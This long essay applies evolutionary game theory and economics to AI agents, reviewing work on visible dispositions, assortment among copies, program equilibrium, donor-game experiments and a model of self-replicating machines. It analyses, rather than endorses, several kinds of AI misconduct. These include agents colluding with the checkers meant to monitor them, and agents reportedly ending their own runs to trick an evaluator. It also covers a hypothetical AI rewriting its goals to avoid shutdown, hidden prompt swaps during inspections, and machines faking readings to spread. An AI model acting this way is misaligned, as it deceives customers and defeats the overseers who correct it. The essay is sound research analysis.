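Courts and returning customers reward an agent for what it has done. An agent can also gain from what others expect it to do, even in a single deal with a stranger. Suppose a customer can pay an agent in advance for a piece of work. If the agent does the work, both gain 2. If it keeps the money without doing the work, it gains 4 and the customer loses 2. If the customer walks away, both get nothing. An agent that always does whatever gains it the most would keep the money. A customer who knows this walks away, so the agent gains nothing, while an agent known to keep its promises gains 2.

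### A conscience that others can see

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that people could want a conscience because it can help others trust them. Blushing may expose a person's lies, but people who know that someone blushes when lying have more reason to trust them in a deal. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a general method for such cases, the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals act on their preferences, but only material payoffs determine how fast each type of individual spreads. A preference for keeping promises can then spread even though people who have it sometimes turn down money, because others treat them better.

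The outcome depends partly on how well others can see an agent's preference. Suppose customers recognize an agent's disposition in a fraction $q$ of deals, and pay in advance whenever they can't tell. Honest agents earn 2 per deal and cheats earn $4(1-q)$, so honest agents multiply faster if $q$ is above one half. If $q$ is lower, cheats spread until they outnumber honest agents. Customers who can't tell then stop paying, so honest agents earn $2q$, cheats earn nothing, and the honest share grows again. The population stays near an even mix of the two. But if customers can never tell, neither type earns anything after customers stop paying, so honest agents have no advantage that would let them recover.

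Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved more general results for two-person games between randomly paired players. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own action. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore efficient, but mutual exploitation is the only equilibrium. Visible preferences can destabilize mutual exploitation because a few newcomers who cooperate only with one another do as well as everyone else against exploiters, and better when paired with each other.

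A rare observation of the other player's preferences can be enough if it reveals them completely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal doesn't have this effect, however often players receive it. A buyer of AI services would therefore learn more from occasionally inspecting an agent's full prompt than from its friendly tone in every email. But an operator can show the buyer one prompt and run another.

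Selection can also favour unpleasant dispositions when others can see them. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, found that types with an incentive to retaliate do better, even though revenge can't undo the damage. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, argue that the same mechanism can favour both honesty and vengefulness, even without repeated dealings. A market that rewards agents for being unable to break promises could therefore also favour agents that can't forgo revenge.

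### When agents meet their own kind

Even if nobody can see dispositions, helpful agents can prosper if they mostly meet other helpful agents. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences selection would then favour. The answer is a mixture of self-interest and a simple moral test:

$$u(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $x$ is the agent's own action, $y$ is the other agent's, and $\pi$ is the agent's material payoff. The last term is what the agent would earn if everyone acted as it does. An agent with $k = 0$ is purely selfish, and one with $k = 1$ does what would be best if everyone did it.

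Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly mild conditions, selection favours the type whose $k$ equals the degree of assortment. Assortment is the probability that a helpful agent's partner is helpful minus the probability that a selfish agent's partner is helpful. It is 0 when agents meet at random and 1 when they deal only with their own kind. It is one half between siblings who inherit each trait from one parent at random. When $k$ equals assortment, the established population already does whatever would earn a rare newcomer the most, so a newcomer who acts differently can't earn more.

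Suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 3. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 for helping and 0 for refusing, so that $\pi(x,y) = 3y - x$. Then

$$u = (1-k)(3y-x) + k(3x-x) = 3(1-k)\,y + (3k-1)\,x$$

The agent helps if $3k - 1$ is positive, that is, if $k$ exceeds one third. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* points out that this is Hamilton's rule from biology, which says that helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

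For example, if half of all agents help and assortment is 0.4, helpers meet helpers in 70 per cent of their dealings and selfish agents meet helpers in 30 per cent of theirs. Helpers then earn 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1 per dealing, and selfish agents earn 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If assortment is only 0.2, the shares are 60 and 40 per cent, so helpers earn 0.8 and selfish agents earn 1.2.

The threshold is this sharp only because the benefit of being helped doesn't depend on whether one helps in return. In another prisoner's dilemma that Alger and Weibull analyze, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Agents in this game never cooperate if $k$ is below one quarter, always cooperate if it is above two thirds, and cooperate some of the time in between.

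This kind of morality is different from kindness. Suppose two people each choose A or B and gain only if their choices differ, with 2 going to the one who chooses A and 1 to the one who chooses B. In a country where everyone chooses A, a selfish visitor chooses B, so the local they meet gets 2. A visitor with $k = 1$ does what would be best if everyone did it, which is to pick at random, so the local gets only 1 on average.

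### Copies, colleagues and customers

Assortment among AI agents is easy to overestimate. If 90 per cent of the agents in a market are copies of one helpful agent and agents meet at random, each copy meets another copy in 90 per cent of its dealings. But a selfish fork meets the copies just as often, so assortment is zero and the fork earns more, however common the helpful agent is.

Assortment comes from forks meeting forks, so it depends on how operators introduce changes. Alger and Weibull consider groups of $n$ members who do a share $p$ of their dealings within the group. If a new disposition appears in $m$ members of one group at once, assortment is

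$$p \times \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

They apply this to business students. If classes have 100 students, half of all partnerships are between classmates, and a new teacher changes the ethics of 40 students, assortment is about 0.2. The same calculation would apply to an operator with 100 agents that do half their work with one another. If the operator tries a new prompt on 40 of them, assortment is again about 0.2, which is too low for helping to survive in the example above. The operator would have to change at least 68 agents at once, and changing all 100 would raise assortment to 0.5.

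Within one firm, which agents get copied also depends on whether the operator compares individual agents or whole teams. Suppose ten agents each have one chance to help every other agent on the team. If all of them help, each earns 18 and the team earns 180. If one fork accepts help but gives none, it earns 27, the others earn 15 each, and the team earns 162. An operator who ranks individual agents will therefore copy the free rider, while one who compares teams will copy the team in which everyone helps.

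Human customers get no such protection, because a change to an agent's prompt also changes its copies but not the customer. If agents can tell which group they are dealing with, Alger and Weibull predict some morality within groups and none between them. They expect the same person to be highly moral with family and quite selfish in the market. An AI lineage could similarly be truthful in its internal reports and deceive everyone outside, unless reputation or the law stops it.

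Agents that can't tell copies from customers have to treat both alike. In the example, a lineage that does half its work with its own copies would then help customers too, because the gains from helping copies would offset the losses from helping customers. Hiding the other party's identity could therefore protect customers, though a human customer's email is usually easy to tell from one written by a copy.

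### Agents that read each other's code

Software can reveal far more about itself than a person can by blushing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his examples, CliqueBot, which helps the other player only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, two CliqueBots gain 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets no help and gains at most 0.

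CliqueBot does not help a program that differs from it by even a single comma. In 2022 Critch and colleagues introduced a more tolerant program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will help it, and helps only if it finds one. No program can exploit it. Critch and colleagues showed that two DupocBots help each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each helps only if it can prove that the other will.

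Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that learn only partial information about each other, such as which company made them. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that selection produced. They treat this as a warning because they are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another, and a check is worthless if the checker cooperates with the agent it is supposed to check.

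*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read one another's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 programs and asked whether each program would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

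Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other, and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. Agents told to deceive when it helped did not substantially outscore their opponents, which suggests that agents have less to gain from deception when opponents can read their code.

All these programs were short scripts. A language model's own behaviour is partly random and comes from billions of weights that nobody can read the way they can read a script. Program equilibrium therefore describes agents that leave a decision to a short published rule, such as a bidding formula, better than it describes agents that negotiate by email.

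### Changing one's own goals

An agent may have a reason to change its goals if others respond to them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a highly capable AI system that cares only about making paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, so the system rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. This serves its original goal because it will make more paperclips if it stays on. Such a change makes sense if the system expects it to advance its old goals, needs good treatment from others, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

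Frank's argument suggests that such a system would make itself honest, but Miller and colleagues give an example where honesty is a disadvantage. A castle is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if they can't tell which it is. Suppose the defender loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 10 if the fields are raided. A defender known to be unable to lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so attackers infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroy it. The defender's average loss is 50. Attackers don't believe a known liar, so they always raid the fields, and the liar loses only 10. The honest sales agent has the same problem. If wholesalers know that it would mention any better offer, they can infer from its silence that it has none.

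An AI that can change its own goals also has less reason to protect its reputation, because after breaking a promise it can visibly reform itself and be trusted again. When it reforms, it could hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals. Today's operators can do much the same by editing a prompt before an inspection and changing it back afterwards.

Miller and colleagues expect the most extreme result when many AI systems with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, can't agree to compete less, and would die out from even a slight disadvantage. Each system would keep giving more weight to whatever makes others treat it well, until almost nothing remained of its original goals and the survivors' goals were nearly identical. But the studies of manufacturing firms suggest that competitors in ordinary markets can survive much larger disadvantages. Exact copying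 could make this harder, but a slight disadvantage would still rarely be fatal.

### Lineages as superorganisms

Cooperation may be closest among copies in the same lineage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicted that competition among uploads would favour groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply productivity several times. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Both methods involve deleting copies, which copies that wanted to go on living would resist.

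Deletion also keeps values stable. The group can test a saved copy exhaustively, then replace each duplicate before experience changes it. If the saved copy is honest, its duplicates stay honest too, so a costly value can last this way. But the method preserves bad values just as well, and Shulman warned that billions of identical copies could staff the police force of a permanent dictatorship. A country of superorganisms might also start a war it expected to cost it 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them once it had new hardware.

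Today's agents don't need to evolve this kind of self-sacrifice, because operators routinely shut them down when a task is finished. Some agents may also end their own runs to help others. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that agents did this to get information for others during the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' shared aim was to trick the system evaluating them.

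Loyalty within a lineage can hurt outsiders in less dramatic ways. Normally, the maker of a valuable upload would need copyright law to stop unlimited copying from driving the upload's wages down to the cost of the hardware. Shulman pointed out that a loyal lineage could limit its own numbers without any law and keep the profit. Its customers would pay higher prices, as they do when rival sellers fix prices.

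Market selection tends to preserve such collusion when customers bear the loss, and to remove it when an agent's own operator bears the loss and notices it. If two sellers' agents compete less hard because they are copies, both sellers earn more and have reason to copy those agents. But if a buyer's agent bargains less hard with a seller's agent because they are copies, the buyer pays too much and has reason to replace its agent.

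The same loyalty could help rivals limit competition. Shulman imagined two countries that don't trust each other but want to enforce a treaty. Each could contribute copies from its own trusted lineage to a joint inspection team. Resetting the inspectors to a saved state afterwards would stop them from taking secrets home. He thought such agreements could even prevent the ruthless competition that Bostrom feared.

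### The donor game and its successors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on cooperation across generations of language-model agents, which Hammond and colleagues used as their case study. Twelve agents running the same model each start with 10 units of a resource and play twelve rounds in pairs. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so giving benefits the donor only if later partners reward it. Donors can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that. After the game, the richer half survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continues for ten generations.

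Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, but its success depended on how much the first generation of agents gave. They gave 50 to 54 per cent of what they had in the three runs where cooperation grew, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two where it failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population can't escape mutual selfishness if initial giving is below some threshold.

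In another version, donors could spend resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up richer. Gemini agents did it in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have rewritten the advice to fit its own tendency to be more or less generous, which would change the population even if survival were random. In the Price equation, this would be a transmission effect. Vallinder and Hughes recognized the problem and proposed comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed population.

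*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) shows why a control is necessary. In one condition, agents were removed at random, yet their accuracy at arithmetic rose from 38 to 67 per cent as a model rewrote their prompts. With only ten runs, that rise could have been chance, but a shift of this size in the donor game could easily be mistaken for the evolution of cooperation.

Each donor-game population consisted of copies of a single model. In a market, generous agents would compete with selfish ones from other developers, and a population that cooperates well on its own may be easy to exploit. The agents were also told that the best-performing half would survive, so some may have adapted their strategies to the contest.

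More recent work examines what supports cooperation when agents have reasons to be selfish. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark that tested repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts. In that benchmark, models with stronger reasoning were more likely to act selfishly when they played only once. If the same is true in markets, selection for better reasoning could also spread selfishness towards strangers.

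## A market model in which machines produce machines

An agent whose work includes making more agents can spread without earning its operator anything extra, as long as it makes more copies of itself than other versions do. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) modelled an economy where this could happen. They found that prices can prevent it if buyers know exactly how each machine behaves, but not if buyers are even slightly unsure.

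*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) had already modelled humans and machines in the same terms, as entities that absorb spending, use it to maintain themselves or multiply, and supply services in return. Ely and Szentes added competition between different versions of a machine.

### The model economy

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. A firm is one unit of hardware plus the electricity it buys. It can turn its output into new hardware or the consumption good, one for one. Hardware lasts one round of production, so the economy has to keep replacing it. The supply of electricity is fixed. People own the electricity and the firms.

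Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that receives $e$ units produces

$$f(e) = \frac{4e}{1+e}$$

units of output. (Ely and Szentes use a general function, so these numbers are only an illustration.) A machine with one unit of electricity then produces 2 units of output. People can consume the most if there are 100 machines with one unit each. Total output is 200, of which half replaces the machines and half goes to consumers. Fewer machines would produce less, and additional machines would cost more to replace than they add to output.

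If firms control everything themselves, competition leads them to this outcome. This is an example of the first welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, competitive markets leave no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

Ely and Szentes then let software determine part of the decision. Each machine has a fixed number $h$. It uses its first $h$ units of output to make exact copies of itself and any remaining output to make consumption goods. The firm chooses how much electricity to buy but can't change $h$. The efficient machine has $h = 1$, so it replaces itself once and makes consumption goods with the rest.

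Cutting the power is a crude way to control a machine like this, because it makes copies of itself before it makes consumption goods. With one unit of electricity, a machine with $h = 1.5$ makes 1.5 copies and half a consumption good. If its owner cuts the electricity to a third of a unit, it makes one copy and no consumption goods.

In equilibrium, every market clears, firms make no profit, and each machine replaces itself exactly once. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no variant can replace itself more than once while it is still too rare to affect prices.

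### When buyers can see the software

If buyers know every machine's $h$, each type of machine can have its own price. Ely and Szentes prove that an efficient and stable equilibrium then exists. In their proof, machines that make more than one copy have a price of 0, and all others have a price of 1, the same as a consumption good.

A machine with $h = 1.01$ can be worthless even though it does almost the same thing as an efficient one. In the example, one unit of electricity costs 1, and the machine uses it to make 0.99 consumption goods and 1.01 copies. The consumption goods don't quite pay for the electricity, so the machine is worth something only if its copies are. If the copies sell for 0.90 each, the machine earns 0.99 + 0.909 − 1 = 0.899, so nobody would pay 0.90 for it. The same is true of every other price between 0 and 1. Once buyers expect a price below 1, the price falls to zero,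 and the owner does best to leave the machine unplugged.

But if everyone expects the copies to sell for 1, the machine earns 1, and firms have no reason to avoid it. Ely and Szentes point out that an efficient equilibrium in which every machine costs 1 is unstable, because any variant with $h$ above 1 can invade it. Transparency therefore allows prices to discipline machines but doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds a related ambiguity in a different model, where AI is used to produce more AI. The same prices, wages and total output are consistent with different splits of AI's output between making more AI and making final goods.

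This mechanism differs from the one in premise 3, where operators copy the agents that earn them more. At a price of 1, the self-promoting machine earns its owner no more than the efficient machine does, but it spreads because part of its output is copies of itself, which somebody buys.

### When all machines look alike

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same amount of electricity. A variant with $h$ above 1 then makes more than one copy per round and takes over. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is always unstable in this case, and that in the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only other machines.

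| | Efficient economy | Machines only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 100 | 300 |
| Electricity per machine | 1 | 1/3 |
| Copies made per machine | 1 | 1 |
| Consumption goods per machine | 1 | 0 |
| Total consumption | 100 | 0 |
| Price of one unit of electricity | 1 | 0 |

The second economy is stable because each machine gets only enough electricity to make one copy per round. A variant built to make more would run out of power. A variant that set aside a tenth of its output for people would make only 0.9 copies and die out. People still own all the electricity, but it is worth nothing because no machine can use it to make anything people want.

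### Why a little noise is enough

One result concerns buyers who have almost complete information. Before buying a machine, they see a reading equal to the number of machines its maker produced plus a random error $X$ between $-a$ and $a$. An efficient machine makes one copy, so its reading is always between $1-a$ and $1+a$, and buyers know that something is wrong if they see a reading above $1+a$.

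A variant makes $h$ copies. Its reading stays in the normal range if $h + X$ is at most $1+a$, which has probability $G(1+a-h)$, where $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is $x$ or less. In the worst case for the variant, buyers destroy all the copies whenever the reading is impossible for an efficient machine. Otherwise they treat the copies as normal and give them the usual electricity. The variant therefore multiplies each round by at least

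$$h\,G(1+a-h)$$

If this is above 1 for some $h$, that variant can invade. At $h = 1$ it equals exactly 1, so the question is whether it rises or falls as $h$ increases. Its slope is

$$G(1+a-h) - h\,g(1+a-h)$$

where $g$ is the density of the error, meaning how likely each size of error is. At $h = 1$ the slope is $1 - g(a)$. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous. Errors above $a$ never happen, so the density has to fall smoothly to zero at $a$. The slope is then 1, and a variant that makes slightly more than one copy can always invade, however small $a$ is.

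For example, suppose errors have a triangular distribution, most often near zero and steadily rarer up to a maximum of $a = 0.1$. The chance of an impossible reading is then $(h-1)^2/(2a^2)$ for $h$ up to 1.1. A variant with $h = 1.01$ produces 1 per cent more copies, but only 0.5 per cent of its readings reveal it, so it multiplies by at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 per round and invades. With $h = 1.05$, 12.5 per cent of readings reveal it and the bound is about 0.92. A bound below 1 doesn't prove that the variant would fail, since buyers might be less strict than the worst case assumes.

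The September 2025 version of *An Economy of AI Agents* called the result a "stark failure" of the first welfare theorem. But the guaranteed advantage is small, and it shrinks quickly as readings improve. With triangular errors, the largest advantage a variant can be guaranteed is about $a^2/2$ per round. At $a = 0.1$, its numbers relative to efficient machines double in about 140 rounds, and at $a = 0.01$, in about 14,000. If a round is the three-year life of a piece of hardware, 140 rounds take more than 400 years; if a round is a day, they take less than five months. Variants may spread faster when buyers don't destroy every suspicious machine.

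### When the proof stops working

The proof depends heavily on how the error behaves near its limit. Suppose that all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are equally likely. The density then drops suddenly to zero at the edge instead of falling gradually, which Ely and Szentes's assumption rules out. The chance of an impossible reading becomes $(h-1)/(2a)$, so the bound is

$$h\left(1 - \frac{h-1}{2a}\right)$$

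The bound's slope at $h = 1$ is $1 - 1/(2a)$. If $a$ is below one half, the slope is negative and the bound stays below 1 for every $h$ above 1.

| Copies made ($h$) | Bound with triangular errors | Bound with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.001 | 0.996 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| 1.05 | 0.919 | 0.788 |

(Both columns assume $a = 0.1$. The triangular figure for 1.02 is just below 1 before rounding.)

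With uniform errors, this proof no longer shows that the efficient economy is unstable, and in the model that economy can be stable. In the efficient equilibrium, ordinary machines can sell for any price, because each firm buys one and sells one. Suppose the price is zero. A firm that sees an impossible reading knows that $h$ is above 1, so it would lose money by running the machine and leaves it unplugged. This is the worst case for the variant, so the bound equals its true growth rate. That rate is below 1 for every self-promoting variant, so all of them die out. At a price of 1, however, most of a suspicious machine's copies would still find buyers, so firms would have a reason to run it and the variant could spread.

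The theorem doesn't extend to every kind of imperfect information. Variants that make only slightly too many copies are the hardest to stop, because the chance of detecting them must be at least about as large as the excess. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many copies must be detected about 1 per cent of the time. With triangular errors it is detected half as often as necessary, and with uniform errors five times as often.

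Whether real monitoring is more like the first case or the second is an empirical question. An operator who judges agents by quarterly profits may be almost unable to distinguish a small excess from noise. Computing bills, by contrast, can show exactly how many copies ran, though it is much harder to know whether the work needed that many. Even rare exact checks could make a large difference. With the triangular errors above, inspecting one machine in 200 at random would cancel the variant's guaranteed advantage, provided that buyers destroyed the copies whenever an inspection or a reading exposed the variant.

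### What buyers could learn over time

Everyone in the model expects all machines to be efficient, so buyers treat any reading that an efficient machine could have produced as proof that the machine is efficient. This is reasonable while variants are extremely rare. With triangular errors, a reading of 1.09 is twice as likely from a machine with $h = 1.01$ as from an efficient one. If one machine in a million is such a variant, that reading raises the probability that the machine is a variant to only two in a million. But if half of all machines are variants, it raises the probability to two thirds, and buyers should pay less.

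The rule becomes stranger if errors have no upper limit, which Ely and Szentes allow. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of 1.5 is then about 270,000 times as likely from a machine with $h = 1.5$ as from an efficient one. Buyers in the model still pay the full price, because an efficient machine could have produced that reading.

Ely and Szentes show that variants can begin to spread, but not how far they spread once buyers start to notice them. They also do not trace how the economy moves from the efficient equilibrium to the one without consumption. They compare equilibria in which every firm uses the same type of machine, so their analysis does not cover a lasting mixture of efficient and self-promoting machines.

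Buyers also see only one reading, from the machine that made the machine for sale. If they could combine readings from many machines with the same software, the errors would mostly cancel. With triangular errors, about 67 readings would separate $h = 1.01$ from $h = 1$ by two standard errors. Exact copying makes this easy in principle, since 67 copies could supply the readings in a single round.

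As with a shared reputation, this works only if buyers know which copies belong together. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that systems for identifying and registering agents are still missing, and that without good record-keeping, agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. In Ely and Szentes's model, the errors are random and machines can't influence them. A machine that could always fake a normal reading would be as hard to identify as a machine in the economy where all machines look alike. Prices can therefore restrain self-promotion only if reports about machines are honest, or if buyers have some other way to check them.

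### Repairing machines

The model also assumes that machines install their own software on every new machine, whereas today operators usually choose which version to run. Even if agents did the installing, copying errors could limit a variant's spread, as they can for dishonest agents. In the triangular example, a variant with $h = 1.01$ loses its guaranteed advantage if one in 200 of its copies comes out efficient.

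Ely and Szentes defend keeping $h$ fixed by arguing that a more complex strategy would only give machines more opportunities to invade. The argument is convincing when nobody can tell the machines apart. An agent that adjusted its output to prices might serve people well, but a variant that ignored prices could outgrow it.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to stop people from changing $h$. In the numerical example, if machines sell at a price $p$ below 1, a self-promoting machine earns its owner $(h-1)(1-p)$ less per round than an efficient one. With $h = 1.5$ and $p = 0.5$, the difference is 0.25, so an owner who could edit the software would have good reason to. At a price of 1 the difference is zero, and the owner might not bother.

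The economy without consumption would be especially easy to repair. Electricity is free there, so a firm that built one machine with $h = 1$, and knew that it had, could give it a full unit of electricity and get a consumption good every round. The catastrophe lasts only as long as no firm can do this. Firms can already alter some models, but *An Economy of AI Agents* stresses that developers can't be sure what a trained model is optimizing. An owner could therefore change a machine's instructions and still not know its new $h$.

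*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggested changing three other assumptions in an earlier draft. One was constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. Rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. But the fixed supply of electricity already limits machines to 300 in the example, and people still starve. A lower limit wouldn't help people if machines still used their whole output to replace themselves.

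The post also noted that people in the draft can only destroy a mutant when they detect it, and proposed richer contracts between humans and machines. The machines in the model can't respond to a contract, because $h$ is fixed, but owners might if they could edit $h$. When machines sell for 1, an owner earns the same from a self-promoting machine as from an efficient one, so even a small expected penalty would be a reason to correct the self-promoting one.

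It also suggested considering mutants that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. In Ely and Szentes's model, each extra copy takes the place of a consumption good. If a mutant instead took electricity from rival machines and made as much for people as those machines had, its lineage could take over the economy without reducing consumption.

*Tapes Together Strong* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from a simulation in which self-replicating programs have to earn their energy by solving tasks together. The programs settled on strategies that don't destroy other programs. In Ely and Szentes's economy of identical-looking machines, by contrast, a variant gets the same electricity no matter how little it produces for people. Making machines earn their electricity would help only if the money came from consumers, since a self-promoting machine can also pay for its electricity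 by selling copies of itself to other firms.

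## Who decides which agents are copied

People still usually decide which AI agents to copy. Researchers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about how much this matters. Some think competition leaves people so little choice that AI will evolve much as wild animals did. Others compare AI agents to dogs, which became tame because people decided which ones could breed.

### Choice under competition

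*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which match premises 1 to 3. Those conditions don't determine which traits spread, so Hendrycks also claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition could make natural selection the dominant force in AI development, whatever developers want.

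An agent is "selfish" in this sense if it tends to spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Hendrycks wrote that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a cash machine that replaces a bank clerk may be selfish too, so the spread of selfish products is unsurprising. For honesty, it matters more which particular traits spread than whether selfish products do.

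In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, most companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. Hendrycks expected the agents with the looser instruction to do better, because they can do everything the others can and can also break the law when they expect to get away with it. He is right if nobody can tell the agents apart. But if customers pay in advance and can recognize an agent that would keep their money without delivering, that agent loses their business.

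Agents could also spread because they are hard to remove. Suppose an operator runs two agents that do equally good work, but its business has come to depend on one of them so heavily that switching it off would halt the business. If the operator needs to save money, it will switch off the other one.

Hendrycks considered the people who make these choices, and argued that companies that resist handing more decisions to effective AI will lose to rivals that don't. A company that insists on a scrupulous agent would face the same pressure and eventually have to give in or close. How soon depends on how closely its survival is tied to its profits. The studies of manufacturing firms found only a loose connection between the two, so many companies could probably keep using a scrupulous agent for years.

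His historical evidence is that AI developers have already traded safety for performance. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed, but they gave up this transparency for neural networks that work better and that nobody fully understands. This shows that developers will sacrifice a safety property when the reward is large enough. It is weaker evidence about honesty, because few lies bring as large a reward as the switch to neural networks did.

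In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked people who warned of AI catastrophe to put their argument into a formal model. Ely and Szentes do this for one mechanism.

### Domesticated agents

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces," which place populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These dimensions include how closely copies resemble their sources, whether small changes in design cause small changes in success, and how much success depends on an individual's traits rather than luck. A population can fit the standard picture of natural selection well on some dimensions and badly on others.

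Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection is a poor model for AI development. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, so lines of descent become tangled. New versions can come from a complete redesign instead of many small changes. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations in animals occur regardless of their effects.

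These differences weaken the analogy with wild animals, but they don't protect honesty. If one sentence in a prompt makes a sales agent bluff, a rival can paste it into an unrelated agent, and the sentence then spreads faster than any lineage could. An operator who foresees that bluffing will be profitable can also order it directly instead of waiting for selection to make it common.

Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better comparison. According to *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Dog breeders, by contrast, have selected hard against aggression towards people. If buyers want obedient AI, even ruthless competition between AI companies could make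 it more obedient.

But a guard dog can obey its owner and still be dangerous to everyone else. The sales agent that bluffs is domesticated, since it follows instructions, earns money and doesn't resist being switched off. Only the wholesalers have reason to complain, and they don't decide whether to copy it. Domestication therefore answers the fear that agents will turn against their operators better than the fear that they will deceive outsiders.

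Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI would be a grave danger if it "went feral", meaning that it reproduced and competed without human supervision. They leave aside the separate concern that a capable system might seek power because it helps with almost any goal, even if the system had not evolved to seek it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, a warning published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. In the simulation Tierra, an example of an ecosystem, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Such digital worlds have produced parasites, including some that live off other parasites.

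Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equated this with his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. In July, PNAS published a condensed version of his objections, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, together with a reply. Both sides consider ecosystem selection dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeders provide.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves coding agents, is a borderline case. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues thought such methods were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry classified the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people had chosen the tests.

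Both descriptions fit, because people set the criterion but software applies it. For example, an operator could run a program that copies the previous day's most profitable sales agent every night. The operator would have chosen profit as the criterion and could stop the program at any time. But if lying increased profits, the program could copy a lying agent without anyone having decided to, and the operator might not know that its agents had started to lie.

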